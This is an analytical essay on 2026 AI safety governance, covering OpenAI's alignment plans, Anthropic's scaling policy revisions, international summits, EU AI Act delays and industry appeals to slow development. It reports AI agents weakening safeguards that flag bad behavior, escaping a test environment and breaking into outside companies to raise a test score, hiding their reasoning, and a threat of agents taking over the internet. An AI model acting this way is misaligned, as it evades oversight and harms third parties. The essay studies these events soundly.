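Sabotage would make all of this harder. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. That doesn't show that the agents were scheming, but AIs doing alignment research would be working on the same kind of safeguards. Reading a model's reasoning is also becoming less reliable. Pachocki writes that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it out.

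### AI could speed up capability research first

Companies can usually tell when a model has become better at programming, because it passes more tests. Pachocki says current training methods generally improve easily measured skills faster than others. If so, AI may become good at making models more capable before it is good at judging whether they are aligned. That would leave less time for alignment just as the work began to speed up.

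OpenAI responds that an automated AI researcher can also do alignment research. The software can do both, but the company still has to decide what to use it for, just as it had to decide how to use its chips in 2023.

In August 2026, OpenAI restricted experiments on its Astra models because they might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for training and experiments on those models fell by 59%, OpenAI reports. Experiments on its other models expanded enough to offset about 85% of the fall. The restriction may well have made the research safer, but it left the total amount of research almost unchanged and did not direct the spare capacity toward alignment.

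Staff contributions to safety and alignment at OpenAI rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any research area the company tracked. That counts against the idea that OpenAI itself is putting off safety work until 2028. But the company attributes the rise partly to the aftermath of a July security incident in which its agents went beyond their instructions. The incident affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Part of the extra effort may therefore have been a response to something that had already gone wrong.

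After the incident, OpenAI also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, which shows that pausing is possible, at least briefly. The company says it will slow down or stop whenever it finds continuing unacceptably risky, but it admits that safety may not keep pace with capability.

### What the plan requires today

The plan gives governments and charities only some guidance on what to fund. The 2023 announcement listed research that had to come before the automated researcher, and the bumpers essay recommends much of the same work. But neither specifies how much of that work is still missing or who should pay for it.

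The most urgent task is learning to judge research that people can't grade unaided. Better AI can help, but someone has to show that its help is reliable before anyone depends on it. Developers also need ways to monitor AI systems that do research, and these must still work if the systems stop reasoning in readable text. Both kinds of method need testing by people who try to defeat them. Anthropic's essay proposes that one group of researchers deliberately build a misaligned model, knowing every safeguard it will face, and try to get it past all of them. If the model gets through, the safeguards need work, but if it doesn't, that is weaker evidence of safety, because the group can try only a few of the possible kinds of misaligned model.

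Some of this investment has begun. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models' alignment and its safeguards. They could give OpenAI a second opinion on whether its evidence is convincing. The 2023 test of success needed such an opinion but included no arrangement for getting one.

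A developer also has to decide in advance what evidence would be good enough to continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI still calls that standard an aspiration.

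Outsiders can fund much of the research on judging and monitoring, but they can't supply frontier models, guarantee that alignment gets enough computing power or delay a release. The plan therefore needs OpenAI to commit to doing these things.

A promise of computing power would be easier to check now than in 2023, because OpenAI already measures how long its agents work, how much computing power different models use and which research areas its staff contribute to. It could commit a stated share of its current computing power and agent time to alignment, publish the amount used each quarter and let one of its outside assessors check the figures.

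## Safety thresholds and standards left for later by companies, governments and the EU

In its 2023 pledge, OpenAI set a date and a share of computing power. Two months later, Anthropic promised to bring in stricter safeguards if a model became capable enough to be dangerous in a particular way. A safety threshold like this doesn't depend on guessing when the capability will arrive. But someone has to write down the threshold and the safeguards before a model gets there, and companies, governments and European standards bodies have all left part of that work for later.

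### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, help people with modest resources make biological weapons, and it called for stronger protection against misuse and theft than ASL-2. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had defined these two levels in detail and intentionally left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. In 2023, language models did little except chat, and it was hard to say what safeguards a model several generations ahead would need.

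Anthropic intended the gap to be temporary. It promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed a model at the level below, so it would need tests for recognizing an ASL-4 model by the time it had an ASL-3 one. This was close to a concrete requirement, with a named party responsible and a deadline set by an event instead of a date.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records the main changes since then.

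| Version | What Anthropic added or specified | What it loosened or left open |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Safeguards for ASL-2 and ASL-3 | ASL-4 and above |
| 2.0, October 2024 | A threshold for AI that greatly advances AI research | Case-by-case arguments replaced fixed tests; full assessments came every six months instead of three |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two separate thresholds for AI research, with more detail on safeguards | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
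| 2.2, May 2025 | Nothing major | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Public safety goals and regular risk reports | The strictest safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry |
| 3.1 and 3.4, April and July 2026 | A revised definition of AI-accelerated progress | Fewer employees see fully unredacted risk reports |

Anthropic dropped the promise about future tests in an update on March 31, 2025, saying that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups, so a model might cross one threshold long before another. That is a fair objection to numbered levels but a weaker reason for not writing the next tests. The same update did add some detail about what lay beyond ASL-3. Anthropic switched on its first ASL-3 safeguards in May, about when the ASL-4 tests would have been due if it had kept the promise.

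Anthropic narrowed its requirement on insiders in the same month that it introduced the ASL-3 safeguards. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the bigger danger was large numbers of users getting around its safeguards. It may have been right, but a company that writes its own requirements can also narrow them just when it has to meet them.

The level that Anthropic had specified, ASL-3, did lead to investment. To meet it, the company built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. It says the policy forced it to treat such safeguards as conditions for a launch, and that it could meet them at reasonable cost. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks.

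Anthropic never did the same for ASL-4. The waiting hypothesis predicts this contrast, since the company paid for the safeguards it had defined and kept putting off the ones it hadn't. But ASL-4 was also much harder to meet. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organization, on protecting models from the most capable state hackers. RAND called its highest security standard "currently not possible" and expected a company to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

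### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the company's original commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

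One of several reasons Anthropic gave was that the tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

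Another reason was that governments had not acted. Anthropic had expected that some later safeguards would be impossible for one company to put in place alone, and had hoped that by then "the world would clearly see the dangers" and governments would help coordinate. Instead, American policy shifted toward competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also admits that its uncertainty about the tests gave it a weak case for asking others to act.

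This is unusually direct evidence of waiting. Anthropic left part of its policy for later, partly in the hope that governments would have taken a role by then, while governments lacked the clear evidence that might have persuaded them to act. But Anthropic gives at least as much weight to competition. It argues that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models.

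Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 loosely enough to make compliance easy, but says it rejected this because it would have defeated the purpose. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, argues that being honest about constraints is better than leaving in place commitments the company would not follow. But it warns that other companies could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

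The new policy does include some promises that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead in building a "highly capable" model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match their safeguards, and delay if necessary until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay.

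If OpenAI also adopted the second promise, both companies would have to keep strong safeguards if they both already had them, but if neither did, both could wait indefinitely without breaking their word. The first promise avoids this problem because it requires the leader to add safeguards first. However, it applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable model, and OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

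### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

One threshold in the policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. If AI systems do much of the work of improving their successors, other dangerous capabilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation dramatically accelerates AI progress.

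The policy defines dramatic acceleration as a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings two years of normal progress. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together have the same effect as a ninefold increase in computing power. Two years of such progress would equal an 81-fold increase. To achieve that in one year while computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years. Doubling researchers' productivity would therefore probably not be enough.

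Anthropic revised its definition of the threshold twice in 2026 and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". One difficulty is how to treat AI's contribution when progress is slowing for other reasons. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI tools, and the tools restore the old pace. AI has then doubled the pace. Under the July version this doesn't count, because progress might continue at a steady rate and the threshold is meant to capture a process that keeps accelerating.

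On November 10, 2026, Anthropic said in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of its application to sell shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, it had published a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it said it did not think that model met the threshold. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the first is about where research is heading and the second is about a single model.

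Zinner compared three versions of the filing. In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had already happened to it. That is a good reason to count expected progress as well as observed progress. Benchmarks measure finished models, so the research behind those models is over by the time a faster trend is visible across several of them.

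### METR's assessment

In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought the survey offered little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them.

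Between August and October, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying the acceleration more closely, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on models, computing power and staffing. Lorica (2026) summarizes the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

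The estimates of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving vary a good deal.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August 2026 | Less than 2 times |
| METR's calculation from the private version of that report | 1.97 times |
| METR's main estimate, published in November | About 2 times |
| METR's range, depending on how it analyzes the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
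| METR's estimate with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |

This range is too wide for a threshold of exactly 2 to settle the matter by itself. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from the published version that Anthropic had crossed it.

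Outsiders can't check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models, to avoid helping other developers accelerate. Those forecasts are the most important of the redacted evidence because Anthropic's decision rests on expectations. Avoiding speeding up rivals is a serious reason for secrecy, but it means the public can see little of the argument behind Anthropic's conclusion.

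Still, the case shows that a company will sometimes apply a threshold it has defined, even at an awkward time. Anthropic announced the decision to potential investors, in a document where a misleading statement could expose it to lawsuits. Anthropic had a decision to announce, and METR had a figure to dispute, only because the threshold existed.

The immediate consequences are modest. Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behavior by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research, more systematic alignment assessments and better internal attempts to break its safeguards. If a risk report on a model that crosses the threshold omits important information, an outside expert with no financial interest in Anthropic must review a nearly complete version and publish an opinion.

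Anthropic's plan for this threshold includes no automatic halt, though the company says it would strongly consider pausing in some cases. The stricter recommendation, which is for the whole industry, calls for a strong argument that even insiders with full access could not use the models to cause a catastrophe and that the models have no dangerous goals of their own. In November, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

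### From Seoul to the Paris Call

In May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made a similar promise at an international AI summit in Seoul. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, with thresholds beyond which a model's risk would be intolerable unless reduced. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below their thresholds.

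At the same meeting, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks and to discuss proposals before the Paris summit. Each company chose its own thresholds, which could differ, so the shared ones were supposed to set a common level of unacceptable risk.

The companies did better than the governments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had safety frameworks by the Seoul meeting, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had published theirs by the Paris summit, though some other signatories missed the deadline. The governments arrived in Paris without shared thresholds. The companies had a narrower task with a public deadline, and they needed no one else's consent to complete it. Shared thresholds required agreement between countries whose companies compete.

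Political interest had also shifted away from safety. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes organizations hastily arranging their own events in hotels around the city to present company frameworks and discuss security threats. In the main hall, speakers announced investments, including €109 billion of private money for AI in France. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* is more positive, because the side events showed real progress in research on managing risks. It also notes that Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration, partly because the declaration gave too little practical clarity on global governance.

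Since then, some governments have made the frameworks compulsory. New York has joined California in requiring the largest developers to publish them, and the EU has a code of practice for companies that build general-purpose models. Anthropic counts these laws as a success for its original policy. But a law like California's lets each company choose its own thresholds, so it doesn't define how much risk is too much.

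The Paris declaration of November 2026 again promised a common framework. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the version published by the office of its host, President Emmanuel Macron, refers to the Seoul commitments as groundwork and mentions the urgency of "tangible and immediate results". Governments in Seoul had agreed to work on something similar two and a half years earlier, and this time there was no deadline and no common risk limit.

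Other parts of the text are also cautious. According to the version from Government.nl, developers will support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that lets few outsiders test its models could therefore argue that it already complies. On serious incidents, the signatories recognize the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

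The firmest new promise is to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and create a public repository of testing tools. This could help researchers compare models, and outsiders can at least check whether the repository exists.

The list of signatories is slightly uncertain. Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies, while the Dutch government lists nine of each, adding Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone and omitting the Japanese company Sakana AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions, but the United States did not sign. Without the countries where most of the leading developers are based, the signatories could agree on a risk limit and still have little power to enforce it on the most capable models. Each signatory therefore has a respectable reason to wait for Washington and Beijing, whether or not it believes that alignment will be solved.

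### The European rules that waited for their standards

The EU's AI Act shows a different kind of delay, since its duties were already law. The Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI, such as systems that help decide whom to hire or who gets credit, to manage risks, check data quality, keep records and arrange human oversight. These rules were due to start on August 2, 2026.

The EU AI Act states the duties in general terms and leaves the details to harmonised standards, which are technical documents written by European standards bodies. A company that follows the standards is presumed to comply with the law. It may comply in another way, but must then prove that its own method is good enough. The European Commission had asked for the standards by April 2025, but they were late. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, says difficulties with technical standards contributed to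 the decision to postpone the rules.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the AI Act's high-risk rules apply a set period after the standards or other suitable guidance became available. CADE Project's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* describes the plan, part of a package of changes to digital law called the Digital Omnibus. The EU's legislators chose fixed dates instead.

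| | Original law | Commission's proposal | Law as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | Six months after the Commission finds the standards or guidance adequate, and by the end of 2027 at the latest | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | Twelve months after that finding, and by August 2028 at the latest | August 2, 2028 |

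Under the proposal, a company would usually have had the standard for at least six months before it had to comply, so it would not have had to guess which compliance system to build. But it would not have known when the six months would start, and it could have gained from delaying the start.

Suppose a company that sells hiring software will have to spend €1 million a month on compliance once the rules apply. The standards could be ready in January 2027, and if the Commission accepts them immediately, the rules start in July. If the company's experts on the standards committee drag out the discussion for three months, the rules start in October and the company saves €3 million. This incentive lasts until about June 2027, after which further delay gains nothing because the rules will start by a fixed final date anyway.

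Under the adopted law, the rules start in December 2027 whether or not the standards are finished. Dragging out the discussion no longer helps the company, because it would have eight months to prepare instead of eleven. It therefore has a reason to help finish the standards, though it may still hold out for one that suits its product, as companies on such committees often do.

Because the date is fixed, if the standards don't arrive until November 2027, companies will have about a month to adapt to them. The amended law also requires the Commission to request unified standards that cover both the AI Act and existing product laws. These should make compliance simpler, but they give the standards bodies more to do before the deadline.

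Whether companies prepare also depends on whether they believe the new date. The amendments were in force by July 29, 2026, four days before the original deadline, so a company that had prepared on time had spent money 16 months earlier than it needed to. Suppose waiting saves a company €500,000 if the EU postpones the rules again and costs it €2 million in rushed work if it doesn't. Waiting then makes sense only if the company thinks another postponement is more than 80% likely. If the rushed work would cost only €500,000, that threshold falls to 50%. Companies will probably think another postponement is more likely now that they have seen one.

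The amended law also rewards early launches. A system put on the EU market before December 2, 2027, has to meet the requirements only if its provider substantially modifies it afterward, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore release its hiring software in November 2027, leave the design mostly unchanged and avoid the requirements for years. This exemption weakens the incentive to invest in safety before the deadline, though regulators often exempt existing products because redesigning them is expensive.

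None of this shows that companies delayed the standards on purpose. It is difficult to turn phrases such as "appropriate" human oversight into requirements an auditor can check, and committees that work by consensus are slow. Nor were people waiting for alignment to be solved, because the high-risk rules mostly concern how organizations use AI in decisions about people. A company could follow all of them without knowing whether a frontier model would pursue what its developers intend.

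The AI Act deals with frontier models separately, through its duties on providers of general-purpose models. These began to apply in August 2025, and the Digital Omnibus did not postpone them. Providers of the most capable models have to evaluate them, assess and reduce risks to society as a whole, and report serious incidents. So the EU delayed its rules for uses such as recruitment software but kept the rules most closely related to alignment. The delay is useful evidence about how deadlines affect waiting, but it was not a delay in regulating frontier AI.

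### When an early threshold measures the wrong thing

The best argument for leaving thresholds for later is that thresholds written early are often wrong. Anthropic's first policy would have required stricter safeguards once a model could copy itself and keep running without human help. By October 2024, the company had concluded that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for ASL-3 safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further study. If the original version had been written into law, companies might have spent a lot of money on safeguards that weren't needed.

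Fixed procedures also went out of date. Anthropic had planned to assess its models fully every three months, but found that this pushed teams to run frequent evaluations instead of better ones. It had also specified how much computing power to use when trying to draw out a model's hidden abilities, and new research made such details obsolete. A fixed test can also miss a danger nobody foresaw, as crash tests with a single adult-sized dummy missed the risk airbags posed to children.

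Anthropic's current alternative is to require a convincing argument that a system is safe and let the developer choose the evidence. This makes it easier to deal with unexpected risks, but someone has to judge the argument, and Anthropic concedes that one party's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It thinks the best judge would probably be an outside body with authority over all frontier developers. No such body exists, so a flexible threshold again leaves companies waiting for governments. Some of the 2026 calls for mandatory safety standards were attempts to end that wait.

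The defense of waiting is also stronger for what a test contains than for when someone has to write it. Anthropic wrote down a threshold for self-copying, compared it with real models and learned that the threshold was wrong. A company can publish a draft labeled provisional and revise it in public when the evidence changes. The main downside is some embarrassment and wasted work, which is minor compared with building an expensive safeguard around the wrong test.

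Under a 2023 promise that it later abandoned, Anthropic could leave its ASL-4 tests undefined until an ASL-3 model existed, but then had to write its best attempt at them. A government could impose the same duty on every frontier developer without deciding in advance what the tests should measure. It could also require each developer to publish its reasons whenever it changed the tests.

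## The 2026 appeals to slow AI development

In the summer of 2026, people building the most capable AI systems began asking for limits on how fast anyone could build them. A few offered to take some steps alone, but most of what they asked for depended on rivals or governments acting too.

### From June to September

Anthropic published the first appeal, *When AI builds itself*, on June 4. By then, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. Anthropic thought AI might eventually design and build its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. It wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development so that alignment research could keep up, and it expected to slow its own development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Anthropic noted that a credible pause would need rules on what triggers it,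 what ends it and who decides, but didn't propose any.

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, because every company and country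 is under pressure not to slow down alone. It does not yet ask any company to slow down.

On September 3, five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California made the opposite request. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they asked the companies to negotiate a pacing framework among themselves immediately and let outsiders verify it. They still wanted governments to act, but thought AI would probably advance faster than governments could respond.

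Three days later, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common "until shared safety bars are established". Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could then enforce those bars.

Amodei (2026) published the most detailed plan on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It has three steps: each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did.

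Amodei also explained why a slowdown made more sense in 2026 than in 2023, when campaigners called for a pause. He argued that the 2023 models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying them to learn about alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. This is the usual argument for leaving alignment work until later, but Amodei thinks the time for that work has come. He believes researchers can learn a lot from today's models, and that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

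Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

| Appeal | Who should act | By when | Against what test |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 4, option to pause | Leading developers in several countries | No date | Triggers still to be written |
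| July 28, "Pacing the Frontier" | US government, with other countries | No date | None |
| September 3, state legislators | AI companies, jointly | Immediately | Safety progress "demonstrably" ahead of capability, with no measure given |
| September 6, shared safety bars | Companies first, then auditors or governments | No date | The bars, still to be written |
| September 12, first step | Anthropic, then every leading developer | Immediately for Anthropic | Whether evaluators have employee-like access |
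| September 12, other steps | Companies and democratic governments, then rival states | No date | Standards and limits still to be written |

Amodei was more specific about the danger than about the response. He warned in the essay that a misaligned swarm of agents like OpenAI's might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months, but he set no date for agreeing on standards.

### How governments replied

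Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause on September 8, before Amodei's essay appeared. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Amodei partly agrees and would limit any slowdown among democracies to the length of the American lead.

If American companies are nine months ahead and Chinese developers keep up their present pace, slowing to three-quarters speed would shrink the American lead by three months a year. The Chinese would catch up after three years, and the Americans would have gained nine extra months for safety work. Slowing to half speed would use up the lead in 18 months and gain the same nine months. To get the extra year or two that Amodei wants, the Americans would need China to slow down as well. So Bessent's objection leaves room for a short slowdown, but it limits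 how much one country can achieve alone.

The administration Bessent serves in had already held back some American models. Nolan reports that in the two months before the July statement, Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of another. These actions restricted access to the models, not their development, and the administration took them with few rules or public explanations. They show that the government can delay a release even without a published test.

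President Donald Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" on September 14, according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at an event he hosted. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page text that Trump called "morally binding". The accord provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

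In October, the White House and some of the companies added a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) considers it a step toward self-regulation that leaves other questions open. In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on November 19, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). The companies had asked for a mandatory safety bar, but by the end of November the president had offered them only voluntary measures.

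Other governments were more supportive of the idea but not much more specific. Twenty-one countries and the EU called for international oversight of the most capable AI on September 22. Britain promised to work toward standards, but its AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements". The institute wants to help establish good practice that could later inform formal standards.

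On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). In early December, the request was still not binding. A framework completed at the deadline would be ready two months after the end of the period in which Amodei fears an internet takeover, and four months before OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher.

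### A standards body and an antitrust exemption

Companies had hoped that Washington would help them set a common standard. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations wrote in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the industry and the administration might soon agree on a body modeled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body even before Amodei's essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea, as Gold (2026) notes in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*.

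Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the administration. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that they then decided to set up a standards body without it. The body would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. In late September, the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, so in early December they could still meet that target. They had not explained how the body would enforce anything.

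The companies stopped waiting for the government and took on some of the work themselves. But a body without federal backing can't compel Meta or a Chinese developer to join, and members may leave if a standard becomes expensive.

A joint slowdown also raises a legal problem, because antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. The carmakers' antitrust case over emission controls shows that competitors may cooperate to delay a costly improvement, but also that a ban on sharing research can delay it.

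In July, Senators Banks and Schiff proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Senators also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The companies asked Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Law360 reported the administration's view of that request in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

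The companies may not need an exemption for much of the work. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Altman said OpenAI didn't have to wait for an exemption or legislation to address safety. Whether companies could legally agree to slow down was still in dispute on November 17, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the question to contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

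### Do the appeals protect the leading companies?

Critics suspect that the companies want rules that would keep competitors out. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity in asking for both regulation and an exemption. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he would conclude that the appeals were a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control.

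Sacks also objects to mandatory testing before release, which he says would leave models waiting in long queues and handicap the United States against China. Fortune (2026) replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food regulation. That is a fair answer about testing, since safety rules can coexist with plenty of competition. It doesn't answer the complaint about the exemption, because food regulation doesn't involve restaurants agreeing with each other on how fast to improve what they sell.

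How much the leaders would gain depends on the kind of limit. If every company stopped, the leader would stay in front, but a cap on the rate of progress would first affect whoever was improving fastest, and slower rivals could catch up. Rules can also exempt small developers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June, Amodei proposed mandatory outside testing only for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. His proposal would also let the government block any of those models that posed unacceptable risks.

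A company's support for specific laws that would bind it is a better guide to its sincerity. Amodei writes that Anthropic helped pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, and the company published its own proposal for mandatory testing. OpenAI's record looks weaker. Alex Bores, one of the legislators who asked for the pacing framework, accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. A company can still have a commercial motive for proposing a good rule, and Ferguson's doubts about the companies' motives don't show that the danger is imaginary.

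### What the companies did alone

OpenAI slowed down briefly after the July incident by pausing one kind of training for two weeks. It also deactivated and encrypted the unreleased research model involved in the attack. Several outside experts told Fortune that the incident might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company had pledged to stop development until it had better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed by the end of July that the incident crossed that threshold.

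OpenAI didn't need an agreement, a law or a shared safety standard to pause. But the pause was short and followed a break-in carried out by OpenAI's own agents, so the company had its own reasons to find out what had gone wrong. The pause is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would stop for six months over a danger that had not yet caused damage.

Outside evaluators are a more lasting change. Amodei's plan would give them offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman called this a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same. By November, Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI had named four organizations to assess its models and safeguards. Both companies acted within about two months on a step that was specific and put neither at much of a disadvantage to its rivals.

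There is less sign of a slower pace. On September 23, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, but there was no published speed or schedule that outsiders could check this against. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra three weeks earlier and followed it with GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. These releases don't prove that nobody slowed down, since they might have come sooner without the appeals.

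### "We do not yet have a plan"

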